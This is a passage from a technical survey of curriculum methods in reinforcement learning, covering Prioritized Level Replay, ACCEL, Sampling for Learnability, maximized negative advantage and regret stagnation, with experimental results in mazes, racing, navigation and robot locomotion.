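Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel tested PLR on the 16 Procgen games in 2021. For each game, they trained agents on 200 levels for 25 million steps, ran every method ten times, and tested the agents on unseen levels. The average test return with PLR was 128% of the return with uniform sampling, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 games.

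The gains varied widely between games. In BigFish the return nearly tripled, from 3.7 to 10.9, while in Maze it stayed at 5.5. Without BigFish, the average gain would be about 17% instead of 28%. Adding PLR to UCB-DrAC, a method that alters the images the agent sees during training, raised the return from 130% to 176% of the return from uniform sampling.

Both parts of the replay rule were necessary. Sampling by score alone or by staleness alone did considerably worse than uniform sampling. The result for score makes sense at a temperature of 0.1, because PLR would spend nearly all its time on one level and the other levels' scores would never change. The result for staleness is harder to explain, since sampling by staleness should spread practice about as evenly as uniform sampling does.

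In his thesis, Jiang reports that the average size of the one-step temporal-difference error works almost as well as the original score. Scores based on how unsure the agent is about its next action helped in some games and hurt in others.

The best evidence that PLR produces a curriculum comes from two Minigrid environments whose levels have known difficulty. PLR was not given the difficulty ratings, but it gradually shifted practice from easy levels to hard ones. In the harder environment, the agent may have to find a key under a box and move a ball out of the way to open a door. PLR took about 4,000 updates to find a useful curriculum there. After that, its agents, which trained on only 6,000 levels, did better on average than agents that sampled uniformly from the full set of about 4 billion, though each method was run only three times.

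### Why robust PLR trains on less data

In the original method, the agent trains on every level it plays, including the new random ones. Jiang and colleagues introduced robust PLR, which uses the agent's play on new levels only to score those levels and trains the policy only on replayed ones. At a replay rate of 0.5, robust PLR therefore trains on only half of the agent's experience.

The argument for this treats PLR as a game between a student and two teachers. One teacher always replays the levels on which the student's regret is highest, and supplies a fraction p of the training episodes. The other supplies random levels for the remaining 1 − p. Suppose all returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, and let R* be the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, the student's policy π satisfies

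$$\max_\theta \text{Regret}^\theta(\pi) \;\le\; R^* + 2\,(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$$

Jiang and colleagues print this as a lower bound, but their proof gives the upper bound shown here. They also switch the meaning of p in the discussion that follows.

The bound holds because, at equilibrium, the student cannot raise its training return by switching to another policy, including the minimax regret policy. Switching to that policy would lower its return by at most B⁺ − B⁻ on each random level, and random levels have a weight of 1 − p. The switch can therefore raise its return by at most (B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)/p on each replayed level, since a larger gain would raise the training return overall. Because the replayed levels are the ones with the highest regret, the student's worst-case regret can exceed R* by at most this amount. When p is at least one half, this amount is no larger than the one in the bound.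 When p is smaller, the bound allows more regret than is possible, so it holds trivially.

Returns in the maze lie between 0 and 1. At a replay rate of p = 0.5, the bound allows the student's worst-case regret to exceed the optimum by 1, the full range of returns, so it guarantees nothing. At p = 0.95, it allows an excess of 0.1. The allowed excess is zero only at p = 1, when the student never trains on random levels. PLR still needs new levels to fill its buffer, but it can add them and keep the excess at zero by scoring new levels without training the student on them.

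Jiang and colleagues also construct a case in which training on random levels raises the worst-case regret. Suppose p is 0.5, payoffs run from 0 to 1, and there are two special levels and many ordinary ones. Each special level has a specialist policy that earns 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Two other policies, one for each special level, earn slightly more than 0.5 on that level, 0 on the other special level, and slightly more than 0.25 on every ordinary level. A student that chooses a specialist at random keeps its largest regret at 0.5, the minimum. But when half its training is on random levels, the student earns slightly more by choosing at random between the other two policies, and its largest regret rises to almost 0.75.

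That student earns some reward on the ordinary levels, where the specialists earn none, so whether it is worse depends on what the developer wants. As with PAIRED, the guarantee applies only at equilibrium. In practice, the replay teacher can choose only among a few thousand buffered levels, which it ranks by estimated regret.

### The maze and racing experiments of 2021

Jiang and colleagues compared PLR and robust PLR with domain randomization and PAIRED. They also tested Replay-Enhanced PAIRED (REPAIRED), which replaces the random generator with PAIRED's learned one and gives each student its own replay buffer. The students play the generator's new levels but train only on replayed ones.

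The maze agents trained for 250 million steps on mazes with up to 25 walls and were tested on eight kinds of unseen maze. The CarRacing agents trained for 5 million steps on random tracks and were tested on 20 Formula One circuits. In CarRacing, an agent can earn up to 1,000 points, spread over the length of the track, and loses 0.1 points per step. The table shows average test returns over ten runs.

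| Method | Mazes | Formula One tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

The evidence for robust PLR is stronger in CarRacing than in the mazes. In CarRacing, robust PLR clearly beat PLR with the same amount of driving and half as many policy updates. On many of the tracks, its worst attempt also scored higher than any other method's worst attempt, and a method that aims for minimax regret should improve the worst attempts. In the mazes, the difference between 0.6 and 0.5 is about the size of the uncertainty. The improvement was statistically significant when both methods had made the same number of policy updates, but robust PLR then needed 500 million steps, twice as many as PLR.

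In CarRacing, PAIRED's generator found tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist learned habits that worked badly even on simple tracks. The tracks became simpler as training went on, and the protagonist eventually couldn't drive on the easier tracks of the original CarRacing game. Replay prevented much of this damage, but REPAIRED still did worse than domain randomization, which was hard to beat because random tracks already contain some hairpin turns and the dense reward makes them easier to learn from.

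The maze results depend on the number of walls. When Jiang and colleagues allowed 50 walls instead of 25, domain randomization and all the replay methods solved almost every test maze after about 500 million steps, and PAIRED did worse than domain randomization. They chose 25 walls for the main comparison because the methods performed too similarly with 50. They also point out that the domain randomization baseline in the 2020 PAIRED experiments had only 25 walls. PAIRED's generator had 50 turns to place walls, so some of its advantage in those experiments may have come from denser mazes.

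Two other details weaken the maze evidence for replay. Jiang and colleagues chose the settings by testing on three of the eight mazes used in the final test, and PLR had more settings to tune than domain randomization. Training for 250 million steps also took about 40 hours with domain randomization, 100 with PLR and 160 with PAIRED, so domain randomization could have trained for more than twice as many steps as PLR in the same time.

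### How ACCEL edits levels

Replay can only reuse levels that the generator has already produced. In a maze run of a million episodes, about half are on new levels. A layout that comes up once in 10,000 draws would appear about 50 times, and PLR could then replay it often, but one that comes up once in 10 million draws would probably never appear. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that replay depends completely on the quality of the generator's levels, and expect random search to become less effective as the level space gains dimensions.

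In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) addressed this with Adversarially Compounding Complexity by Editing Levels (ACCEL), which builds new levels from ones that have already scored well. The standard version works as follows.

1. The program fills part of the buffer with simple levels, such as empty rooms.
2. In most episodes (80% in the maze and 90% in BipedalWalker), it replays a level according to PLR's rule, and the agent trains on it.
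3. It then makes a few random edits to that level. In the maze, it makes five, each of which adds or removes a wall or moves the goal. In BipedalWalker, it makes three, each of which moves one parameter up or down by a small step, such as 0.2 for the height of the stumps.
4. The agent plays the edited level once without training on it, and the level enters the buffer if its PVL is high enough.
5. In the remaining episodes, the generator supplies a new level, which the program scores in the same way.

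ACCEL can build hard levels through many small edits, even levels that a random generator would almost never produce in one draw. Parker-Holder and colleagues followed one maze through 63 generations of edits. Agents from four stages of training could all solve the 27th version, but only the two trained longest did well on the 63rd.

ACCEL assumes that regret changes smoothly, so a small edit to a high-regret level usually produces another high-regret level. A single added wall can break this assumption by sealing off the goal. This does limited harm, because a sealed maze should score close to zero and stay out of the buffer, and ACCEL only needs enough of its edits to produce useful levels.

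Editing can also fill the buffer with levels descended from the same few ancestors. In a small grid world with lava, Parker-Holder and colleagues measured how many of the highest-scoring levels descended from just ten starting levels. The share was much higher with a buffer of 4,000 levels and no new random ones than with a buffer of 10,000 and 10% random sampling. The agent with the more varied buffer did better on test levels, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of buffer size from that of the new levels.

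### Does the gain come from editing or from an easy start?

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested ACCEL on 12 kinds of unseen maze and on six BipedalWalker courses. They ran each method five times in the maze and ten times in BipedalWalker, except for PAIRED in the maze, where they used results from the 2021 experiments. PLR here refers to the robust version.

| Method | Mazes solved | BipedalWalker return |
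|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 39% | −3 |
| Domain randomization | 62% | 61 |
| PLR | 71% | 103 |
| ACCEL, starting from random levels | 88% | 141 |
| ACCEL, starting from easy levels | 90% | 203 |

In the maze, the improvement comes from editing. ACCEL did about equally well from either starting point, and replacing its edited levels with the same number of extra random ones lowered the success rate after 10,000 updates from 79% to 58%. Training a network to choose the edits didn't help; the success rate was 74%.

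In BipedalWalker, the easy start appears to matter more than editing. Editing raised the return by 38 points over PLR, not much more than the uncertainty in the comparison, and starting from easy terrain added another 62. PLR and domain randomization sampled from the full range of terrain from the beginning. Many of those levels are useless to an untrained walker, which may learn to stand still to avoid the penalty for falling. The experiment doesn't show how well PLR would have done with an easy start.

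ACCEL's agents also transferred to much larger mazes. On mazes of 51 × 51 cells, they succeeded in 53% of attempts, compared with 25% for PLR, while the other methods failed. At 101 × 101 cells, ACCEL's success rate was only 8%, and PLR and domain randomization both had 4%. The successful agents roughly kept to the left-hand wall, a strategy that works in mazes whose walls are all connected.

On BipedalWalker's Hardcore course, which mixes all the obstacles, an agent trained with ACCEL earned an average return of 236. An ordinary agent trained directly on that course for a billion steps earned 239. Training on a broader range of terrain therefore barely lowered the ACCEL agent's return on this course, though neither agent reached the 300 that counts as solving it.

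Parker-Holder and colleagues also compared ACCEL with Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), an earlier method that evolves a population of terrains together with specialist agents. ACCEL produced terrain of similar difficulty with less than 0.5% of POET's training steps. But its single agent solved only 12% of a new set of extremely hard terrains, though PLR's agent solved just 1%. ACCEL's agent also rarely succeeded on six terrains modeled on ones that POET's specialists had solved. This test was harder for ACCEL because its agent faced a new layout every time, while POET needed to solve only one fixed layout for each setting of the parameters.

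An easy starting level isn't always available. An empty room is simple to build and easy to solve, but Parker-Holder and colleagues note that in a game like hide-and-seek, an easy level may need a more complicated design. Editing is also limited to the free parameters the developer provides. If these include walls but no doors, editing can't produce a locked door.

### Replay inside a learned world model

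Later methods have kept the buffer but changed how levels are scored or generated. *PACE* (2026) makes a provisional update on each level and scores the level by how much the network's weights change. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) changes the generator by replacing the simulator with a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent will see after each action.

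They trained a world model for each of seven Procgen games on a million steps from 200 levels, recorded from expert, half-trained and random players. The agent then trained entirely inside the model. Here a "level" is a starting image from the recordings paired with a length for the imagined episode, and PLR's buffer stores these pairs. Half of the training episodes replay a pair from the buffer, and the other half use a random start and length. The agent trains on both, as in the original PLR.

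Over three runs of each method, replay improved the average return on unseen levels in all seven games, by 16% to 41%, compared with an agent that trained in the same world model but always used random starts and episode lengths. In CoinRun, PLR at first chose episodes about as long as those chosen by random sampling. After about 4 million of the 5 million training steps, it began to choose longer ones, which suggests that a curriculum had developed.

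Their score resembles PVL but takes the positive part of each one-step error before adding the errors up. In the earlier example of a goal sealed off behind a wall, the predicted value rises when the goal comes into view and later falls. The fall cancels part of the rise in PVL but not in this score, so an unsolvable level can rank highly if it leads the agent to predict reward it can't get.

A world model can also make mistakes that a simulator doesn't. If it predicts a reward that doesn't exist or lets the agent pass through an obstacle, the agent's return may be higher than the value network predicted, and PLR would then replay the mistake. Güzel and colleagues average the reward predictions of several networks, which should reduce such errors, but they don't measure how often high-scoring episodes contain them. They acknowledge that the quality of the imagined levels depends on how varied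 the recordings are.

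## Do the scores in use pick levels the agent can learn from?

PLR and ACCEL can only be as good as the scores they use to rank levels. Two of these scores, PVL and MaxMC, are meant to approximate regret. In August 2024, Rutherford and colleagues found that buffers built with these scores consist mostly of levels the agent has already mastered. Most researchers had assumed for three years that the approximations were good enough.

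### Scoring 2,500 levels

The test used the single-robot version of JaxNav, in which a robot crosses an 11 × 11 metre map using a laser scanner with a 6-metre range. Rutherford and colleagues tested, on randomly sampled levels, the best agent that PLR had produced with MaxMC. From these levels they collected 2,500, spread evenly over ten bins of success rate from 0 to 1. They ran the agent again on each level, for 512 steps in each of ten parallel copies, and averaged the level's PVL, MaxMC and learnability scores.

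MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight positive correlation with success rate. A good substitute for regret should fall as the success rate p rises, because regret is 1 − p on a solvable level where the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. PVL had a weak correlation with learnability, but it varied so much between levels that many mastered levels scored as high as half-solved ones.

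Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot's poor value estimates, mentioned earlier, are to blame. A simple calculation shows how poor predictions could produce this pattern. Suppose the network predicts the same value v on every level. PVL then averages p(1 − v), which is proportional to the success rate. MaxMC is 1 − v if the agent has ever solved the level and −v otherwise, so after n attempts it averages

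$$1 - (1-p)^n - v$$

which also rises with p.

A better network reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the prediction lies halfway between the true success rate p and 0.7, PVL averages p(0.65 − 0.5p). A level the agent solves 10% of the time then scores 0.06, a half-solved level scores 0.20, and a mastered level scores 0.15 when it should score 0. Since mastered levels are far more common than half-solved ones, they can easily fill the buffer.

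Rutherford and colleagues also measured what the buffers contained, averaged over training and three runs.

| Levels | Mean learnability | Mean success rate | Median success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.01 | 69% | 99% |
| PLR buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 85% | 96% |
| PLR buffer, MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% | 98% |
| ACCEL buffer, PVL | 0.01 | 94% | 95% |
| ACCEL buffer, MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% | 100% |
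| Levels selected by learnability | 0.22 | 59% | 61% |

PLR and ACCEL kept out many of the levels the agent always failed, since the average success rate was higher in their buffers than in the random sample. But the replacements were mostly levels the agent always solved, so the average learnability hardly changed. The 50 highest-scoring levels in the buffers also had very low learnability, so replaying only the top of the ranking would not have helped.

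### Does regret itself work?

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether the problem was regret itself or the estimates of it by building an oracle, a method that uses information a normal teacher lacks. The oracle sampled only levels with a route to the goal and ranked them by 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate over repeated attempts. In single-robot JaxNav, the oracle was the only method that matched selection by learnability on both the random levels where the agent did worst and a hand-designed test set.

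Without that restriction, the same score favored unsolvable levels and the agent did badly. Regret is p* − p, where p* is the best success rate any policy can achieve. On an unsolvable level, p* and p are both 0, so the regret is 0, but 1 − p is 1, the highest possible score.

Results with the oracle support the idea that high-regret levels are worth practicing, but they don't test the theorem about minimax regret, which applies only at equilibrium. The oracle gave its highest scores to solvable levels on which the robot always failed. Training on these may have worked only because JaxNav also rewards the robot for getting closer to the goal.

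The oracle needs a solvability check, which many environments lack. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* adds that even exact regret can be a poor guide, since an agent can't always learn from the levels where it has the most room to improve.

### Where learnability comes from

The idea of practicing on tasks of intermediate difficulty is older than UED. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) trained agents to reach many positions. They called a position a goal of intermediate difficulty if the agent reached it between 10% and 90% of the time. They estimated these rates from recent training attempts and used them to train a generator network to propose more goals in that range. Any lower limit under 25% and any upper limit over 75% gave essentially the same result.

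Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, replaced the range with a formula. Their method, ProCuRL, favors tasks with a high value of p(p* − p), the agent's success rate multiplied by its regret. They derived it from a very simple learner. Suppose a task has two actions, one of which succeeds with probability p* while the other never succeeds. If the agent picks the good action with probability q, its success rate is p = qp*. A basic policy-gradient learner with no baseline changes its weights only after a success. It then raises the weight of the good action by η(1 − q), where η is the learning rate, and lowers the weight of the other by the same amount. On average, one attempt therefore moves the weights toward their target by

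$$2\eta\, p\left(1 - \frac{p}{p^*}\right)$$

If every task can be solved reliably, p* is 1 and the expected progress is proportional to p(1 − p). Tzannetos and colleagues didn't know p* in their experiments, so they set it to 1 for every task. That choice can make the teacher overestimate the expected progress on tasks where chance limits how often any agent can succeed.

The proof assumes that practice on one task has no effect on any other. This is a serious limitation for UED, which aims to teach skills that carry over to new levels. The formula measures how much the agent can improve on a level, which may differ from how much training on that level improves the agent on others.

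The experiments compared ways of choosing tasks from a fixed pool. In one environment, the agent had to move a point through a gate to a goal. In another, based on the teaching language Karel, it had to use simple commands to turn one grid into another. The table gives the average reward on the training tasks after a million training steps.

| How the teacher favors tasks | Gate | Karel |
|---|---|---|
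| Learnability, measured with extra attempts | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Learnability, from the value network | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| PLR | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Recent rise in predicted value | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| None (uniform sampling) | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Easiest tasks, by p | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| Hardest tasks, by 1 − p | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Favoring the hardest tasks worked very badly, as it did in JaxNav when Rutherford and colleagues didn't restrict the levels. Estimating p from extra attempts gave the best results, but raised the total from 1 million steps to about 17 million in the gate environment and 34 million in Karel. Estimating p from the value network took fewer steps and worked nearly as well in Karel. These agents received a full description of the task, so predicting success was probably easier than in JaxNav.

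### Sampling for learnability

Tzannetos and colleagues needed a success rate for every task in the pool, which isn't possible when there are practically unlimited levels. Rutherford and colleagues' method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), estimates success rates for a large random sample of levels and keeps the best ones for a short time. With the default settings, SFL works as follows.

1. The program generates 5,000 random levels.
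2. The current agent plays each level for 2,000 steps, starting again whenever an episode ends. It doesn't train on these attempts.
3. The program calculates the success rate p on each level and keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest p(1 − p).
4. The agent trains for 50 updates. In each update, it plays 256 levels, half of them drawn evenly from the 1,000 and half newly generated.
5. The program discards the 1,000 levels and starts again with the updated agent.

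SFL has no staleness term because levels don't stay in its buffer long enough for their scores to go stale. It also scores each level from several attempts, while PLR uses one. In a maze with a 250-step limit, 2,000 steps allow at least eight attempts. Eight attempts are enough to distinguish levels the agent solves half the time from levels it has mastered, but too few to reliably find levels it has only just begun to solve. If the agent's success rate on a level is 5%, it fails all eight attempts 66% of the time, and the level scores 0.

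Scoring levels can take more simulation steps than training the agent. In JaxNav, 50 updates use about 6.6 million steps, while scoring 5,000 levels takes 10 million. For Minigrid, Rutherford and colleagues scored 25,000 levels every 100 updates, which takes 50 million steps for every 6.6 million of training. The extra steps took little time because a graphics processor ran thousands of simulations in parallel and scoring needs no gradients. In Minigrid, scoring took 2.2 seconds for every 35 seconds of training. A full run in single-robot JaxNav took 46 minutes with SFL, 42 with PLR or domain randomization, and 84 with robust PLR. With a slow simulator or a real robot, scoring could easily take longer than training.

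### Testing an agent on its worst levels

Rutherford and colleagues also wanted a better test than a few hand-designed mazes, which are an arbitrary sample. They sampled 10,000 random levels known to be solvable and had the agent attempt each one ten times. They then ran the agent again on the few per cent of levels where it succeeded least often, and reported its average success rate in the new attempts. They call this the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a term from finance for the average loss in the worst cases.

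The second round of attempts matters because bad luck can make a level look hard. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every level. After ten attempts at each of 10,000 levels, the worst 1% will average about 58% success by chance alone. New attempts at the same levels bring that average back to about 90%. The retest can still overestimate the agent's success on the hardest levels, because some levels that only looked hard take the place of levels that really are.

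CVaR measures each agent's performance on the levels that agent finds hardest, so it reveals weaknesses that an average over all levels hides. But because all the levels come from the random generator, CVaR can't measure how well the agent handles layouts that the generator almost never produces.

### Results in four environments

In single-robot JaxNav, all methods had similar average success rates over the 10,000 levels, but SFL did better on the worst ones. Rutherford and colleagues gave SFL fewer training updates here so that it used no more computing time than ACCEL.

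In JaxNav with four robots, SFL scored each level by adding up the robots' learnabilities, and it beat every other method on both random and hand-designed maps. PLR and ACCEL did no better than domain randomization. The comparison was less even because every method had the same number of updates but SFL took longer. On one type of machine, a run took 25 hours with SFL and 18 with ACCEL.

Most methods performed similarly on the hand-designed Minigrid mazes, but SFL was clearly better on the worst random ones. On easier mazes, with at most 30 walls instead of 60, its advantage disappeared.

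The fourth environment was XLand-Minigrid, a grid world in which each task has its own goal and rules for how objects interact. The tasks come from a database of 3 million. SFL beat PLR and domain randomization on the worst tasks and on a separate test set, with the same computing time as PLR. ACCEL couldn't be used because the tasks come ready-made.

SFL's advantage in JaxNav is unlikely to come from extra tuning, since Rutherford and colleagues used 60 tuning runs for SFL, 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL. PLR and ACCEL did better when they scored levels by learnability instead of MaxMC. SFL still outperformed them, so its sampling procedure may help too.

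Leaving out the levels the agent always or never solves accounts for only part of the gain. When Rutherford and colleagues left those levels out but scored the rest equally, much as Florensa and colleagues had done, this method beat all the older UED methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid but did worse than SFL. Moving the peak of the score from a 50% success rate to 60% slightly improved results in JaxNav, but moving it to 99% gave poor results. A score that was highest for rarely solved levels, which made it similar to regret, did about as well as learnability in JaxNav but did poorly in XLand-Minigrid. A score that was highest for nearly mastered levels did much worse than learnability in JaxNav but came closest to it in XLand-Minigrid.

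### A larger test in Kinetix

Later in 2024, Matthews and colleagues used SFL on the random physics scenes of Kinetix, a much more varied set of tasks. Every 128 updates, they scored 12,288 random scenes and kept the 1,024 highest-scoring ones. Each agent trained for 5 billion steps on small, medium or large scenes, then attempted hand-designed scenes of the same size.

SFL solved more of these than domain randomization at all three sizes. The scenes SFL selected had high average learnability throughout training, while the random scenes had low average learnability. Removing the filter for trivial scenes made little difference to SFL, because SFL already scores those scenes 0. Both methods did worse as the scenes grew. On large scenes, the agent trained by domain randomization solved fewer test scenes than an agent that acted at random.

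In preliminary Kinetix experiments, PLR and ACCEL with MaxMC didn't significantly outperform domain randomization in medium or large scenes. Better settings might have helped. But a Kinetix agent sees the entire scene, so the results weaken the idea that MaxMC fails only because the agent can't see enough. The value network may have made poor predictions for another reason, such as the variety of the scenes.

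### Maximized negative advantage

*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* adopted learnability because of these findings. *TRACED* proposed a new approximation of regret that takes the environment's transitions into account, and a measure called co-learnability. In January 2026, Mead and colleagues proposed maximized negative advantage (MNA) as another replacement for PVL and MaxMC.

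They argue that PVL measures the wrong thing, because it is high when the agent does better than expected, and agents usually do worse than expected on hard levels. MNA instead measures how far an attempt falls below its most promising point. For n steps from time t, it calculates

$$\hat G_t^{(n)} = \max_{0 \le k \le n}\Big[\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j r_{t+j} + \gamma^k \hat V(s_{t+k})\Big] - \Big[\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\gamma^j r_{t+j} + \gamma^n \hat V(s_{t+n})\Big]$$

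Each bracket adds the rewards so far to the value predicted for the rest of the episode. The score averages this gap over different values of n, giving less weight to longer stretches, and then averages the result over all steps of the attempt.

Suppose the predicted value is 0.3 at a corner and rises to 0.7 when the goal comes into view, then the agent takes a wrong turn and the prediction falls to 0.2. If we ignore discounting, the gap over these two steps is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. If the agent had gone straight to the goal and the predictions had kept rising, the gap would have been 0.

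The gap is linked to regret because an agent in a deterministic environment could repeat its actions up to the most promising point and then continue with its usual policy, so the best possible return is at least as high as the true value at that point. This argument fails when the network's prediction is too high. For example, if a wall seals off the goal, the agent may still predict a value of 0.7 when it sees the goal. The gap then grows to 0.7 by the end of the episode, although the regret is 0.

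Mead and colleagues therefore set the MNA score to 0 on any level the agent has never solved. PVL and MaxMC don't need this rule because both tend to be low when the agent gets no reward, but this also makes them favor levels the agent solves easily. With the rule, MNA can favor hard levels without favoring impossible ones.

### Building the maze as the agent explores

Mead and colleagues also used MNA to train a level generator, in a method called Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen). It starts with an unbuilt maze and a student that sees a 5 × 5 patch in front of it. Before each of the student's moves, the generator fills in any unbuilt cells in that patch with floor, walls, a key, a door or the goal. The generator then receives the part of the MNA score that comes from the student's steps until more cells need filling in. PAIRED's generator, by contrast, gets a score only once the maze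 is complete.

The generator therefore gets many small rewards instead of one at the end, and doesn't have to design cells the student never sees. The mazes also vary more because the student's path is partly random. But the layout isn't fixed when the episode starts, so the generator can react to the student, for example by putting the goal in a direction the student hasn't looked.

Mead and colleagues trained agents on ordinary 13 × 13 mazes, on mazes with a key and a locked door, and on a version of Sokoban. They ran each method eight times and tested the agents on hand-designed levels. Every test level for the key mazes required the agent to unlock the door. The table shows average success rates.

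| Method | Score | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | None | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | Learnability | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR | PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR | MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR | MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL | PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL | MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL | MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| Generator that builds the whole maze first | MNA | 34% | 8% | Not tested |
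| DEGen | MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

In the key mazes, PLR did much worse than domain randomization when it used PVL or MaxMC as its score, but much better when it used MNA. SFL also fell well behind PLR with MNA. Mead and colleagues suggest that learnability may miss something because it depends only on whether the agent reached the goal, not on how the attempt went. Learnability is also the same for any maze the agent solves half the time, whether or not the maze requires the key.

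In Sokoban, however, MNA did no better than MaxMC when used with PLR, and much worse when used with ACCEL. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, because a single unreachable box makes a level impossible. Mead and colleagues suggest that many of the solvable levels are hard, so MaxMC is less likely to fill the buffer with easy ones. SFL scored 2%, which is harder to explain, but all methods used the settings from the maze experiments, and these may have suited SFL badly.

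Mead and colleagues compared DEGen with PLR and ACCEL, all using MNA, on the same key-maze tests. DEGen's main advantage appeared when they enlarged the training mazes.

| Training mazes | DEGen | PLR | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 | 93% | 84% | 90% |
| 17 × 17 | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| 21 × 21 | 80% | 43% | 31% |

Random layouts that require the key are so rare in the largest mazes that replay has few of them to reuse. DEGen takes about four times as long to train as PLR or ACCEL, which makes it a poor choice at 17 × 17, where it only tied with PLR. Mead and colleagues didn't test SFL in the larger mazes. DEGen also requires information about which parts of a level the agent can see, which is simple to get in a grid but much harder in a three-dimensional game.

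The gains depended on MNA as well as on building levels gradually. When Mead and colleagues trained DEGen's generator with PVL or MaxMC instead, the agents did no better than with domain randomization, and usually worse. A flawed score probably does more damage in DEGen than in PLR, because a generator can learn to produce the levels that the score overrates.

### Measuring progress directly

All of these scores try to predict whether practice will help. A learning-progress score instead measures whether it has helped. Li, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Scaling Rough Terrain Locomotion with Automatic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, used one to train a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. If R_j(i) is the average reward on task i at stage j, their method, LP-ACRL, chooses the next tasks with probability

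$$P_{j+1}(i) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{R_j(i) - R_{j-1}(i)}{\beta}\right)$$

The parameter β controls how strongly the method favors tasks with fast progress. The robot's performance doesn't change on unsolvable or mastered tasks, so the robot practices them little while it is improving at something else.

Earlier methods often used the absolute value of the change, so that a task the agent was forgetting would get more practice. Suppose the rewards on three tasks change by +0.2, 0 and −0.2, and β is 0.1. LP-ACRL gives the tasks about 87%, 12% and 2% of the practice, whereas absolute progress gives them 47%, 6% and 47%. LP-ACRL could therefore give a forgotten task little practice until practice on other tasks starts to improve the agent's performance on it again. In the robot experiments, however, using absolute progress gave hard tasks more practice before the robot could benefit from it,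 because their rewards swung randomly.

The largest experiment had 600 tasks, one for each combination of five forward speeds, six turning speeds, five types of terrain and four levels of difficulty. A task counted as solved if the robot stayed upright for more than 900 steps and kept its speed errors below 30%. LP-ACRL solved 80% of the tasks within 1,500 training iterations, which most of the other methods hadn't done after 3,000. The policy also worked on a real robot, at up to 2.5 metres per second on stairs, slopes and gravel.

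Li and colleagues found that PLR's value errors barely distinguished between tasks, which agrees with the JaxNav results. But they used a simplified PLR without ranking or a staleness term, and they didn't compare LP-ACRL with learnability. Tzannetos and colleagues tested a score related to LP-ACRL's, the recent rise in the value network's prediction. It did worse than learnability in both environments and worse than uniform sampling in Karel (see the earlier table). This isn't a direct test of LP-ACRL, because the score relied on predictions rather than measured rewards.

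Progress is also much harder to measure than learnability. With 100 attempts before practice and 100 after, the difference between two success rates near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a real gain of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Ten attempts are usually enough to show that a level is neither mastered nor out of reach. Learning progress therefore suits a few hundred tasks that the agent practices repeatedly. Under random generation, nearly every maze is new, so there is no earlier result to compare with unless the teacher groups similar mazes.

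## When does an adaptive curriculum stall or skew what the agent learns?

Poor estimates of regret explain many of the failures in the previous section, but a teacher could stop being useful even with the exact regret for every level. Regret compares the agent with the best policy for each level separately, and sometimes no single policy can match the best policy on every level. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) shows that the teacher may then keep choosing levels on which the agent can't improve.

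### Regret that practice can't reduce

The example uses T-mazes, in which a corridor ends in a left and a right branch. The agent earns 1 for choosing the branch with the goal and −1 for choosing the other. Two T-mazes look identical to the agent, but one has its goal on the left and the other has it on the right. The level space also contains ordinary mazes, where the agent earns 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

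If the agent turns left with probability q, its average return in the T-maze with the goal on the left is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. The best possible return is 1, so its regret is 2(1 − q). In the other T-maze, its regret is 2q. An agent that always turns left has regrets of 0 and 2, and one that turns left 60% of the time has regrets of 0.8 and 1.2. The larger of the two regrets is smallest when q is 0.5, where both are 1.0, and more training cannot lower it further.

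In an ordinary maze, regret can't exceed 0.9, even if the agent never finds the goal. A teacher that maximizes regret therefore ends up showing each T-maze half the time and never showing an ordinary maze. This is an equilibrium, so neither the teacher nor the student gains by changing strategy. Under minimax regret, an agent that solves every ordinary maze is also no better than one that solves none, because both have a largest regret of 1.0. Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation.

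The computable scores have the same problem if the value estimates are accurate. The correct prediction in a T-maze is 0, so a success always returns 1 more than predicted. By the earlier simplified calculation, MaxMC stays at 1 and PVL at 0.5. In an ordinary maze, MaxMC is below 0.9 and PVL is at most 0.225, so both scores keep ranking the T-mazes first.

Robust PLR is especially vulnerable because it trains only on replayed levels. The original PLR also trains on newly generated levels, so the agent would still practice ordinary mazes if the generator produced enough of them. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* notes that selecting high-scoring levels tends to work best when the agent also trains on some unselected ones.

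### Solving one game after another

Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter rule, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret. It starts with the usual game between teacher and student. Once this game reaches equilibrium, the rule freezes the student's behavior in every situation that it can reach on the levels the teacher used. The teacher must then choose from the remaining levels, and the student can change its behavior only in other situations:

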